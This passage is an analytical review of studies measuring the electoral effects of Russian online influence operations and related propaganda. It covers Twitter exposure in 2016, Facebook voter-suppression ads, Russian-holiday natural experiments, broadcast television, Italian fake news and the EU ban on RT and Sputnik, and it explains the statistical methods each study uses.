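Unlike Bail and colleagues, Eady and colleagues had a panel that covered the election itself. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names, first in April 2016 and twice more before election day, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers listed every account each person followed, collected the 1.2 billion posts those accounts wrote or retweeted over eight months, and searched them for content from accounts that Twitter later tied to foreign governments.

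The study counted people as exposed to a post if it appeared in their timeline, even if they might have scrolled past it or not logged in that day. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at least one IRA post in their timelines. Eady and colleagues multiplied that share by about 51 million American Twitter users to estimate that 32 million people could have seen one. Few of these people followed a troll account. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposure came through retweets, mostly from ordinary accounts.

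In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines contained an average of about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median number of IRA posts was zero, so the average overstates how many appeared in a typical user's timeline.

### A few people received most of it

In Eady and colleagues' sample of 1,496 respondents, one per cent (15 people) accounted for 70 per cent of all exposure to IRA posts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Based on the study's totals, those 15 people each had roughly 30,000 IRA posts in their timelines over the campaign, while the least exposed 90 per cent averaged about ten. Exposure to news media and politicians was also uneven, but much less so, with the top one per cent accounting for 24 per cent of exposure to news media and 37 per cent of exposure to politicians.

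Later research with better data found the same pattern on other platforms. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's records of what appeared on people's screens, counting a Facebook post as viewed if it was visible for more than a quarter of a second. The study covered 49 networks of fake or misleading accounts, some political and some run for profit. One per cent of US Facebook users accounted for 55 per cent of views of the networks' content, and one per cent of Instagram users for 96 per cent.

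Exposure to unreliable content in general is somewhat less concentrated. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, measured how much people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reports in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that such sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, and that 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of the total. He adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it publishing misinformation twice. Influence operations rotate their accounts, which helps them stay below that threshold.

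These figures make it unlikely that IRA tweets converted a large share of the electorate. They are less informative about the heavily exposed minority, because a sample of 15 people is too small to show much about the effect of 30,000 posts.

That minority was heavily skewed towards strong Republicans, even after Eady and colleagues adjusted for demographics and social media use. They found no similarly high exposure among strong Democrats, which might have appeared if trolls had concentrated on disillusioned supporters of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the nomination. On Twitter, at least, the IRA mainly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

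### Attitudes, and how to test for "no effect"

Eady and colleagues measured changes in 18 attitudes. Respondents gave their own position on eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, and on a left-right scale. They also placed Clinton and Trump on the same nine scales, so the researchers could measure whether respondents had come to see the candidates as further apart. The researchers then related each change to the number of IRA posts in a person's timeline and, separately, to whether there had been any. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and neither indicated greater polarisation.

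A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study is too noisy to detect it. An *equivalence test* distinguishes these possibilities. The researcher picks the smallest effect worth caring about, Δ, then tests whether the data rule out effects above +Δ and, separately, effects below −Δ. If the data rule out both at the 5 per cent level, the effect is probably smaller than Δ in either direction. Running both tests is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval fits entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

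Suppose two studies each estimate an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and the threshold is 0.2. The first study's confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.10, and the second's runs from −0.20 to 0.30. Neither estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level, but only the first study rules out an effect of 0.2.

Eady and colleagues used that threshold and could rule out larger effects for 17 of their 18 attitudes, which is much stronger evidence than a null result alone. Their estimates averaged 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. However, 0.2 standard deviations is a high threshold. Eady and colleagues cite field experiments in which targeted issue adverts shifted attitudes by about 0.01 standard deviations, so IRA posts could have been several times as persuasive as professional adverts and still had effects below the threshold.

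### The vote estimate

To measure changes in voting, the researchers compared each person's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with what that person did in November. A move from Clinton to Trump scored +1, a move from Trump to Clinton scored −1, and no move scored 0. They repeated the analysis with a broader measure that also gave +1 to a Clinton supporter who stayed at home or chose a third party, and −1 to a Trump supporter who did either. A third version used only the final pre-election survey.

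Eady and colleagues used the results to simulate two electorates, one with the exposure that people actually had and one with none. The difference in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The posts therefore probably had almost no effect, and the data are hard to reconcile with a gain for Trump of more than 0.78 points. The other two measures both gave about −0.4. Elsewhere, the article puts the upper limit at under 0.7 points. The discrepancy matters because Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, which is between the two limits.

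One weakness of the scoring is that someone who already preferred Trump in April could not move towards him, so her score could only be 0 or −1. Because IRA posts went mostly to strong Republicans, the scores of the most exposed people had little room to show an effect in Trump's favour. The researchers also ran a version that accounted for each person's April preference and got much the same result, which reduces this concern. But the study still cannot show how undecided voters would have reacted to posts that few of them received.

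Eady and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. They relied on Twitter's list of IRA accounts, which they could not check. They studied only posts on Twitter, so their result does not cover Facebook, Instagram or the leaked emails. They also suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

### Facebook adverts and turnout

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to this picture. It examines whether adverts kept people from voting, an effect that Eady and colleagues' measures of opinion could easily miss. For the six weeks before the 2016 election, volunteers from a commercial survey panel ran a tool that worked like an ad blocker but recorded adverts instead of hiding them. The study uses data from 10,441 people who also completed a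 survey, and whom two data firms then looked up in state voter files.

The researchers used a dictionary of typical phrases to find what they call voter suppression adverts, and human coders checked the results. They counted four kinds: calls to boycott the election, false information about how to vote, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate aimed at that candidate's own supporters. They found 59,771 such adverts on Facebook, none from a sponsor that had reported its campaign to the Federal Election Commission or the tax authorities.

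People who saw the adverts were not a random selection, so the researchers used *entropy balancing* to build a comparison group. This method weights each unexposed person so that the weighted group matches the exposed group on traits measured beforehand. Many sets of weights would do this, and the method uses the one closest to equal weights.

In a made-up example with one trait, half of the exposed people voted in the previous election, compared with three-quarters of the unexposed. Among the unexposed, 90 per cent of previous voters and 30 per cent of previous non-voters turn out this time, so their turnout is 75 per cent. If turnout among the exposed is 58 per cent, the adverts seem to have lowered turnout by 17 points. Entropy balancing counts each unexposed previous voter as two-thirds of a person and each unexposed previous non-voter as two people. Previous voters then make up half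 of the weighted unexposed group, so its turnout is 60 per cent and the gap shrinks to 2 points.

Kim and colleagues weighted their sample on 35 traits, including race, income, party, candidate preference and voting history, to make people who had seen a suppression advert comparable to those who had not. After weighting, turnout was 65.89 per cent among those who had seen one and 67.75 per cent among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The gap was 5.7 points when they compared only people who were identical on all 35 traits, but exact matches are rare, so this comparison used far fewer people.

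The study has advantages over the Twitter research. Its tool recorded adverts that loaded in a person's browser, which is closer to measuring what the person saw than recording whether they followed an account that retweeted a post. The exposure came before the vote, and the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of whether they voted. They also collected the data without help from Facebook.

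### How well the turnout result holds up

Kim and colleagues argue that adverts avoid the problem of self-selection because a person sees one only if the sponsor targets her, but the sponsor's choice of targets can also bias the results. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that the sponsors targeted "weaker links" among Democrats, meaning people who disliked their own party's candidate. Such people were less likely to vote even without the adverts. The researchers adjusted for candidate preference and past turnout, which should remove much of the difference, but advertisers on Facebook could draw on far more information about people than a survey collects. The bias could also run the other way, because the IRA found Black users partly through interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", and people with those interests may be more politically engaged than average.

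The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. The 1.86-point gap is between people who saw suppression adverts and everyone who did not. The researchers also split the second group into people who had seen other political adverts and people who had seen none. The exposed group voted less than those who had seen other political adverts, but the difference was not significant. Nor did the exposed group differ significantly from those who had seen none. Smaller groups make any effect harder to detect, so this doesn't show that the adverts failed. Still, people who saw no political adverts are a natural benchmark for whether suppression adverts keep people at home, and the exposed group did not clearly vote less than they did.

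Among several further checks, Kim and colleagues ran a placebo test using turnout in 2012. An advert shown in 2016 cannot have affected a vote four years earlier, so if exposed people had also voted less in 2012, the groups must have differed from the start. The researchers report that their result passed. This is the most direct answer to the worry about people who were never going to vote. However, voting history was one of the 35 traits, and entropy balancing makes the groups match on whatever goes into it, so the test is informative only if the researchers left 2012 turnout out of the weights when they ran it.

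They also ran a sensitivity analysis to test how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain the result away, and concluded that a plausible one was unlikely to do so. As a rough estimate from a standard formula for linear regression, a hidden trait that explained about 3 per cent of the remaining variation in both exposure and turnout would be enough to eliminate a gap of this size and precision. Whether such a trait exists after 35 adjustments is a matter of judgement, but it would not need to be very strong.

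The turnout data are also incomplete. Voter files confirm that a matched person voted, but a person whom the firms could not match might have stayed at home or might have voted under a slightly different name or address. Kim and colleagues filled these gaps with a statistical model, so part of their "actual" turnout is an estimate. This may have made the result look more precise than it is. If turnout were a yes or no for each of the roughly 8,500 people in the main comparison, a simple difference between two groups would have a standard error (its typical random error) of at least 1 percentage point. The published figures imply about 0.7, though additional statistical adjustment could also explain the lower figure. With a standard error of 1 point, the 1.86-point gap would fall just short of conventional significance.

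One likely error works in the opposite direction and would usually make a real effect look smaller. The tool was a browser extension, which could not record what appeared in Facebook's phone app, so some people counted as unexposed had probably seen suppression adverts on their phones.

Even if the result is causal, it does not measure the IRA's effect, because the estimate combines adverts from many undisclosed sponsors, including the IRA. It also combines adverts with different aims, some of which could succeed without lowering turnout, for example by persuading a Democrat to vote for a minor party.

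*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a randomised trial from the 2020 campaign, found that removing political adverts from people's feeds had no detectable effect on turnout. Few of those adverts would have told people to stay at home, so the trial does not refute Kim and colleagues. Their paper appears to have no published reply yet, but they have deposited their data and code, so others can rerun the analysis.

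### The 4.7 million votes and the 14.2 per cent gap

Two of the study's figures have travelled further than the 1.86 points, and both are easy to misread.

Kim and colleagues write that the drop in turnout "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally". Dividing 4.7 million by 1.86 per cent gives about 253 million, roughly the entire adult population, so the estimate is based on every adult having seen a suppression advert. Their summary for journalists also describes a drop of 1.9 per cent "across the population". But the study compared people who saw the adverts with similar people who did not, so the drop can apply only to those who saw them. If a fifth of adults did, the loss would be about 930,000 votes, assuming the adverts caused the whole gap.

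The paper compares the 4.7 million with a Clinton popular-vote lead of 4.9 million, and Wisconsin Public Radio repeated the comparison. Her actual lead was about 2.9 million. The 4.9 million figure seems to come from applying a 2-point margin to all adults instead of to the people who voted.

The 14.2 per cent figure comes from the researchers' subgroup analysis. They had found that non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states received more suppression adverts than others did. Turnout among those in this group who saw the adverts was 14.2 points lower than among white people in mostly white counties of non-battleground states who did not see them. The two groups differ in race and the kind of place they live, as well as in exposure. The paper cites census figures in which white turnout in 2016 was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout nationally, so a large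 gap would have existed without any adverts. In *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, Petrova (2026) nonetheless described the result as a drop of roughly 14 per cent in the targeted group, compared with counterparts who had not seen the adverts.

A fairer test compares members of the targeted group who saw the adverts with members who did not. Kim and colleagues also made that comparison and found significantly lower turnout among those who saw them, with an estimated effect of 17.3 points. That is very large for a few adverts, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 14.2. Together, the two figures imply that people in the targeted group who did not see the adverts voted at a higher rate than white people elsewhere, the reverse of the national pattern. The figures may come from differently weighted models, and the researchers acknowledge that some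 of their subgroup estimates are imprecise. The finding that turnout was lower among those who saw the adverts is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much lower it was.

### The case against averages

Kim and colleagues also argue more broadly for looking at subgroups. In the broadcast era everybody saw the same message, so it made sense to measure an average effect. A targeted advert reaches only the people its sponsor chose, and the sponsor may not care how it would affect anyone else. Kim and colleagues think Bail and colleagues and Eady and colleagues were likely to find nothing because both pooled all kinds of IRA message and averaged over everyone in their samples.

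This is a fair criticism of the Twitter studies. A roughly representative sample of 1,496 adults would include perhaps 180 Black adults, spread across the whole country. No method could find an effect confined to a few battleground cities in data like that. Kim and colleagues also chose their subgroups based on the pattern of targeting rather than by searching for groups with low turnout, which makes a fluke less likely.

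An average can hide a targeted effect, but establishing that one exists takes good evidence from within the targeted group, where the samples are smallest. Confounding is also likely to be worse there, because an advertiser that picks its audience more precisely leaves fewer comparable people unexposed. Kim and colleagues note that perfect targeting would leave no true comparison group.

### The same method with better data

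Appel and colleagues' study of 2020 shows how much such an estimate can depend on what researchers know about the people they study. Kim, its second author, and the other researchers again used entropy balancing, but this time they had Meta's records of what people viewed, along with survey answers and platform data for nearly 73,000 volunteers.

The researchers had decided in advance to analyse only networks that at least 500 volunteers had seen between two of the surveys. Only two qualified, one run from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia. Both seem to have used American politics to make money from clicks, so they were not influence operations in the usual sense, though their posts looked much like an influence operation's.

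People who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones and more likely to click on partisan news. These associations shrank as the researchers controlled for groups of background traits one at a time, starting with demographics and ending with people's earlier exposure to untrustworthy sources. With all the controls included, none of the six estimates for seeing the posts was statistically significant. Two of the six estimates for engaging with the posts were significant, and one of those linked engagement to greater belief that the election was legitimate.

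Appel and colleagues found in a sensitivity analysis that the remaining estimates were highly sensitive to unmeasured differences between voters, and they warn against treating the estimates as evidence of an effect or of no effect. They note, for example, that Republicans over 45 who approved of Trump and distrusted the media were more likely both to click on the North Macedonian posts and to doubt the election. They had measured all of those traits but doubted that they had measured every trait that mattered.

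The turnout result may still be right, because adverts reach people differently from posts that friends share, and voting is a different outcome from believing false claims. But Kim and colleagues had less information about their participants' behaviour on Facebook. Their confidence that hidden differences could not explain a 1.86-point gap is harder to accept now that many of the same methods, applied to richer data, have supported a more cautious conclusion.

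### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Platform and period | What counted as exposure | Outcome | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bail and colleagues | Twitter, late 2017 | Interacting with an IRA account or having a friend mention one | Polarisation and accounts followed | No detectable effect, with 44 people exposed |
| Eady and colleagues | Twitter, 2016 | An IRA post in a person's timeline | Issue positions and reported vote | Near zero, and large effects unlikely |
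| Kim and colleagues | Facebook, 2016 | A suppression advert from any undisclosed sponsor loading in a browser | Turnout from voter files, partly estimated | 1.86 points lower among the exposed |
| Appel and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | A post from one of two profit-seeking networks on screen | Knowledge, trust in the election, news clicks | Mostly fades after adjustment |

The Twitter and Facebook results for 2016 could both be right. The tweets went mainly to strong Republicans, who had little reason to switch, while the adverts went disproportionately to non-white people in closely fought states, some of whom may have been unsure whether to vote. An advert also seems more likely to discourage a reluctant voter than to convert a supporter of the other side.

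The two studies come closest to contradicting each other on Eady and colleagues' broader voting measure, which counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home. It showed no shift in Trump's favour. But the measure relied on people's own reports of whether they had voted, and the study tested tweets of every kind, few of which would have told anyone to boycott the election.

Eady and colleagues' conclusion deserves more confidence than the finding of an effect on turnout. It rests on four facts: the posts were few compared with ordinary political content, most went to a small number of people, those people already leaned towards Trump, and their votes did not measurably shift. The first three would hold even if the vote estimate were badly confounded. The turnout finding depends much more heavily on one statistical adjustment, and it weakens when the comparison group changes. It justifies further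 study of suppression adverts, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many votes were lost.

None of these researchers could randomly assign who saw what. Bail and colleagues thought the most valid test would be to send troll-style messages to randomly chosen users of a real platform, but they ruled it out as highly unethical. The best substitute is to study an event that changed how much trolling people saw for reasons unrelated to their politics.

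## Natural experiments and studies of polls, markets and regions

Some researchers compare days, towns or countries, rather than individuals, to see whether polls, betting prices or votes moved differently when or where an operation was more active. This can capture effects on people who never saw the operation's content, but most of these studies don't rule out other explanations, and some are based on very few events. One study found that Trump's betting odds fell slightly on Russian public holidays, when the IRA posted less. The best evidence of effects on votes comes from television, which reaches people very differently from fake accounts.

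### Why compare towns and days

Studies of individuals can underestimate an operation's effect if exposed people pass its message on to the comparison group. Comparing whole places reduces this problem. If a fake account convinces a woman in a small town not to vote and she talks two friends out of voting, comparing the town with a similar one that the operation missed would count all three lost votes.

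A town's result includes thousands of people the operation never reached, so ordinary variation can easily hide a small effect. The comparison also doesn't show which people changed.

Towns and days differ in many ways besides their exposure to trolling, so researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that varies exposure almost as if at random. The event must change how much of the operation's content people see, which data can confirm. It must not affect the outcome in any other way, a condition economists call the *exclusion restriction*. A power cut that shut down a troll farm in St Petersburg would probably meet this condition, but a cyberattack that did so and also dominated the American news would not, because the coverage itself could affect the outcome. Data alone cannot prove that the condition holds, so researchers have to argue for it case by case.

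### IRA retweets and the 2016 polls

An early study of the IRA and public opinion had no such event to work with. Ruck and colleagues (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, compared two series over the course of 2016: the candidates' poll numbers and the number of retweets and likes that IRA tweets received. They used *vector autoregression*, which predicts each series from its own past and the past of the other. In simplified form, the equation for the polls is

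poll*ₜ* = *a* + *b*·poll*ₜ₋₁* + *c*·retweets*ₜ₋₁* + *eₜ*

If *c* is positive, adding last week's retweets to last week's poll improves the forecast of this week's poll. Ruck and colleagues found this pattern for one candidate, with retweets leading the polls by about a week. The polls did not predict retweets in the same way. Kim and colleagues report that about 25,000 additional IRA retweets predicted a one per cent rise in Trump's polls.

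This is evidence that changes in retweets preceded changes in the polls, but not that they caused them. News such as Clinton's stumble in September 2016 could produce the same one-way pattern even if trolls had no effect, because Twitter users react within minutes while pollsters need days to interview people and publish the results.

Ruck and colleagues also call one week the optimum interval, which implies that they compared several. The fit at the best of several intervals will tend to be stronger than the true relationship, because it is partly due to chance.

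The size of the relationship is another reason for doubt. About 137 million Americans voted in 2016, so one percentage point is about 1.4 million people. If retweets caused the rise, each one would have won Trump about 55 supporters, which is hard to believe because the messages mostly reached people who already supported him. Retweets might have risen and fallen with the IRA's activity on every platform, in which case the effect per message would be smaller. But they might just as easily have tracked the enthusiasm of Trump's supporters, who did most of the retweeting.

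### Russian holidays and Trump's odds

Almond and colleagues used Russian public holidays as a natural experiment. In 2015 the security firm FireEye had noted in passing that a hacking group, which it suspected the Russian government of sponsoring, seemed to stop work on Russian holidays. Almond and colleagues checked whether the IRA did the same, using the public holidays in Russia's labour code, such as Victory Day on 9 May and Russia Day on 12 June, which mean nothing to most American voters.

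The *first stage* of their two-part analysis measures whether the event changed the activity of interest. English-language IRA tweeting was about 35 per cent lower on Russian holidays than on other days, after adjusting for the season and the day of the week. In the raw data, the drop was about 200 tweets. Almond and colleagues found no decline in the days before a holiday, which suggests the holiday itself was responsible. Cold weather in St Petersburg also seemed to reduce trolling, though much less, and that result disappeared when they compared only days within the same month.

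The *reduced form* leaves out the tweets and measures how the outcome, here the price of bets on the 2016 election, changed with the event. On PredictIt, an American exchange, a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins might sell for 52 cents, which implies a 52 per cent chance of winning. Almond and colleagues examined the 21 days around each of 15 holidays between late 2014 and the election. On the holidays, the Republicans' implied chance of winning was about 0.9 percentage points lower than on the surrounding days, and the Democrats' was about 1 point higher. The researchers found effects of similar size in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a smaller exchange. Adjusting for different trends and seasons barely changed the PredictIt estimates.

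Almond and colleagues consider it unlikely that the holidays caused this dip by affecting American bettors directly, without any Russian interference. PredictIt accepted only American citizens, so Russians taking the day off could not have moved its prices, and American public holidays had no detectable effect on the odds.

### Why they did not estimate an effect per tweet

With a first stage and a reduced form, researchers can usually go one step further and make an *instrumental-variable estimate*. The event acts as the "instrument", and the estimate is a simple ratio:

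effect of trolling on odds = (effect of holidays on odds) ÷ (effect of holidays on trolling)

If a 35 per cent cut in trolling lowers Trump's chances by about 1 point, ending it would lower them by 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 3 points. Almond and colleagues mention this figure but do not treat it as a causal estimate, because they could observe only part of what the Russians were doing.

On a holiday, IRA staff probably also posted less on Facebook and Instagram, and some accounts that Twitter never caught may have stopped posting. These changes could have affected the odds, but the tweet count doesn't include them. For example, if a holiday removed 200 tweets that Twitter later caught and 200 equally persuasive Facebook posts that nobody recorded, dividing the change in the odds by 200 would overstate each tweet's effect by a factor of two.

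The reduced form can still show the combined effect of all Russian interference that slowed on holidays, despite the unrecorded activity. That could include hackers and state media as well as trolls. The 3-point figure would be right for Russian interference as a whole only if all of it fell by the same 35 per cent and its effect grew in proportion to its volume.

### How strong the holiday result is

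The study covers only 15 holidays, so an unrelated news story on two or three of them could have shifted the average, even though the researchers used a statistical method designed for small numbers of groups. The holidays are also not fully independent. Labour Day and Victory Day are eight days apart, so their 21-day windows overlap and some days count twice. Almond and colleagues write that they excluded New Year's Day because Americans celebrate it too, but the total is 15 only if it is included. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the effect was larger when they dropped both January holidays.

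Betting prices are also a poor substitute for votes. A one-point change in the chance of winning is much smaller than a one-point change in the vote. Suppose that traders consider the race even and that their uncertainty about the final margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A small change in the expected margin is then

change in margin ≈ change in probability × 5 × √(2π)

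For a 0.9-point fall in the chance of winning, this comes to about 0.1 points of margin, and even the 3-point figure comes to less than 0.4. The holiday result is therefore compatible with the Twitter study of the 2016 campaign, which found almost no shift in votes but could not rule out one of that size.

The timing of the dip is also odd. Prices are forecasts of the result in November, and a day without trolls in June should hardly change how many people vote for Trump five months later. Because the dates of Russian holidays are public, a trader who noticed the pattern could buy on the holiday and sell afterwards, although fees would have taken much of the profit. A dip that quickly reverses looks more like a change in traders' mood, or in the news they happened to see that day, than a forecast of lost votes. Trolling would still have had an effect, but on a few thousand people who bet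 on politics.

Almond and colleagues also found that holidays had no detectable effect on stock indices, the odds for the 2020 election, or the Hedonometer, an index of how happy English-language tweets sound. The 2020 test was weak because it covered only eight holidays between November 2016 and the end of 2017, when few people were thinking about that election. Still, the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will move by chance. Almond and colleagues fairly call their work a proof of concept. It is the most credible evidence that Russian interference moved an indicator of the 2016 race, but the study needs to be repeated with more events and an outcome closer to voting.

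### Television signals and real votes

Studies of television can measure outcomes better, using official election results, because broadcast signals reach some polling districts and miss others. Hills can block a signal in one village but not the next for reasons unrelated to politics, so researchers can compare results in neighbouring places.

Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, applied this design to Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held shortly after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian analogue television spilled over the border into parts of Ukraine. They combined precinct results with a survey of what people watched, believed and voted for, and found that reception of Russian television substantially increased average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The survey suggested that the broadcasts had changed opinions, not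 just encouraged existing supporters to vote.

The effect varied widely with people's earlier views. Russian television persuaded voters in areas that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. Voters who already disliked Russia either did not respond or became more opposed to it. The average effect was positive because most people in the border region already leaned towards Russia. The same broadcasts in western Ukraine might have had no effect or reduced the vote for pro-Russian parties.

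Television can also shift a large share of votes when it offers something that other channels do not. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when about three-quarters of the population could receive the only national channel independent of the government. Access to the channel reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, increased the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The channel was an ordinary domestic broadcaster, so these figures do not measure the effect of a covert influence operation.

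### Why broadcast results do not transfer to fake accounts

A television channel has an audience from the start and can repeat a message to all of it every evening, while a new fake account has no followers. Viewers usually know which channel they are watching and may have trusted it for years, whereas a covert account depends on people not knowing who runs it. Exposure to television is also much more even. A clear signal lets a whole village watch, while a small minority of Twitter users received most of the IRA's posts.

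*Donetsk don't tell* (Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) compared television with social media. The researchers identified 15 false or misleading narratives that Russia had promoted in Ukraine before the full-scale invasion, then asked a representative sample of 903 Ukrainians which they had heard, which they agreed with and where they got their news. People who watched partisan television channels had heard more of the narratives and agreed with more of them. The researchers found no link between using partisan social media channels and agreeing with the narratives, except on YouTube, where a channel works rather like a television station.

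These are correlations, and the television results may partly reflect the fact that people who already agree with a channel are more likely to watch it. But Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that Ukraine was especially favourable to Russian social media operations, because Russia had long experience there, a shared language and an audience that got much of its news online. If such operations showed little effect even there, it would be unwise to assume that they work as well as television elsewhere.

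One advantage of covert accounts in this comparison is that they can pose as a reader's peers and adapt to each person. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that this could make the accounts more persuasive to individuals but argue that reaching many people this way takes too much work. Their survey predates generative AI, which reduces that work, so it is a weaker guide to today's operations.

### A language border in Italy

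Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2023), in *Does fake news affect voting behaviour?*, used language differences to compare places with more and less exposure to false stories. In the northern Italian region of Trentino-Alto Adige/South Tyrol, residents of some towns speak mostly Italian and those of others mostly German, a divide that predates the First World War. Few people are fluent in both languages. False stories about the 2018 general election circulated in Italian, so residents of Italian-speaking towns were more likely to see them.

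Cantarella and colleagues measured exposure by counting each municipality's likes on Facebook pages that spread false news. They used the number of Italian speakers, based on each municipality's language mix in 1971, as an instrument to predict those likes. To allow for long-standing political differences between the language groups, they compared how each municipality's vote changed between 2013 and 2018. Across 292 municipalities, each additional Italian speaker predicted about half a like, and each additional like added about 0.145 votes for populist parties. At that rate, likes would account for about 76 populist votes in the average municipality in the province of Trento, which had 522 likes and 2,331 voters. The researchers conclude that false news helped populists but does not explain most of their growth.

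In this estimate, Cantarella and colleagues weighted each party's votes by how populist its Facebook posts were, based on their use of exclamation marks and the engagement they received. A vote for the Lega, a right-wing party, counted as 1 in 2018. The published scores imply that the same vote counted as about 0.35 in 2013, because the Lega's posts then had fewer exclamation marks and drew less engagement. If exactly the same people in a town voted for the Lega both times, the party's contribution to the measure would still nearly triple. The weight of a vote for the Five Star Movement, another populist party, fell from about 1.05 to 0.47. Part of the measured change could therefore come from the parties' posting habits. The researchers also estimated effects on individual parties without the score, but their headline figure depends on it.

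The exclusion restriction is also doubtful. It requires that language affected the change in populist voting only through exposure to false news. But Italian speakers also saw more of the Lega's and Five Star's real campaigns, in their own language. German speakers lost an option when Die Freiheitlichen, a radical-right German-speaking party, did not run in 2018, and turnout in the most heavily German-speaking areas fell from over 80 per cent to slightly over 50. Researchers usually look for such problems by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier elections. Cantarella and colleagues could not, because the Five Star Movement did not exist in 2008, and they acknowledge that the restriction itself is untestable.

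The result also changed between versions. In a 2019 working paper, the same researchers reported that misinformation had a negligible, non-significant effect on populist voting in the region. Revisions often improve a study, but a finding that depends so much on how researchers measure populism is weak evidence about the effect of false news, and weaker still about the effect of influence operations, which were responsible for an unknown share of that news.

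### The ban on RT and Sputnik

A government can also create a natural experiment by removing propaganda. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from television and the internet. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) analyses 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users in seven European countries inside and outside the EU.

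A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the ban from that of the invasion, so Caesmann and colleagues used a *triple difference*. They took the change in pro-Russian posting among users connected to the banned outlets and subtracted the change among unconnected users. They did this for the EU and for other countries, then subtracted the second result from the first. In an invented example, average weekly posts fall by 3 among connected EU users and by 1 among unconnected ones, a difference of −2. Outside the EU, they rise by 1 among connected users and by 0.5 among unconnected ones, a difference of +0.5. The estimated effect of the ban is −2 − 0.5, or −2.5 posts a week.

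In the real data, the ban reduced pro-Russian posting by connected EU users by 21.7 per cent. A simpler comparison of all EU users with all non-EU users gave a fall of 13.6 per cent. Most of this fall came from posts that never mentioned RT or Sputnik. Other prolific pro-Russian users also posted less, rather than filling the gap. Caesmann and colleagues think the outlets had been supplying the day's talking points, because EU users' coverage of the topics that RT and Sputnik were promoting fell by 17 per cent. A study of people's direct exposure could miss this kind of indirect effect.

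But the researchers could measure only the first two weeks, because the UK introduced its own ban on 18 March and could no longer serve as a comparison. An earlier version of the study, published by Caesmann and other colleagues in 2024, described the effect as short-lived. The study measured what people posted, not what they believed or how they voted, and someone may stop posting pro-Russian messages without changing their opinion of the war. RT and Sputnik were also open state media, not covert operations.

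Users can also turn to other sources. *Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) followed 492 public Facebook groups in nine European countries that regularly shared conspiracy theories, far-right material and other fringe content. In the three months after the ban, the groups shared far fewer links to RT and Sputnik and did not switch to other pro-Russian websites. However, they shared more from alternative platforms such as Telegram, and the pro-Russian share of those posts about doubled. The study had no comparison group outside the EU, so the war itself could explain some of the shift.

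Studies of takedowns of covert accounts would be more relevant to influence operations than studies of bans on open broadcasters. A 2020 study by Morales, cited by Caesmann and colleagues, found that discussion of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, became more critical on Twitter after the platform banned bots that retweeted him. This suggests that fake support had been affecting what real users said, although it is again a measure of online discussion, not votes.

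News of a ban can also affect politics directly, which would violate the exclusion restriction. In a survey experiment with 900 people in Germany, France and Italy, Caesmann and colleagues told half of them about the ban on RT and Sputnik. Those people rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media about 0.09 standard deviations lower than the others did, though the result was only marginally significant. If a platform announces a takedown shortly before an election, any change in voting could come from the loss of the accounts or from the announcement.

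### Automation and the holiday design

The holiday design works only if an operation needs people at work to run it. Software can post on Victory Day as easily as on any other day, and a language model can write the replies. Almond and colleagues found no significant drop in holiday posting among the Russian accounts in Twitter's three later releases. Automation is one possible reason, but those accounts also posted much less than the earlier ones and may have belonged to other groups.

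A smaller dip makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose random movements in the odds leave an error of 0.3 points in the reduced form. If trolling falls by 35 per cent on holidays, scaling up to the effect of all trolling increases the error to about 0.9 points (0.3 ÷ 0.35). If it falls by only 3 per cent, the error becomes 10 points, and the estimate is useless. Economists call this a *weak instrument*. A weak instrument also magnifies bias, because even a tiny direct effect of holidays on the odds would be divided by the same small number.

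Holidays might still help researchers study operations that use AI under close human supervision. Researchers would first need to check whether posting or the quality of replies changes when the staff are away. If neither changes, they would need an event that affects the software instead.

### Events that could isolate the effect of AI

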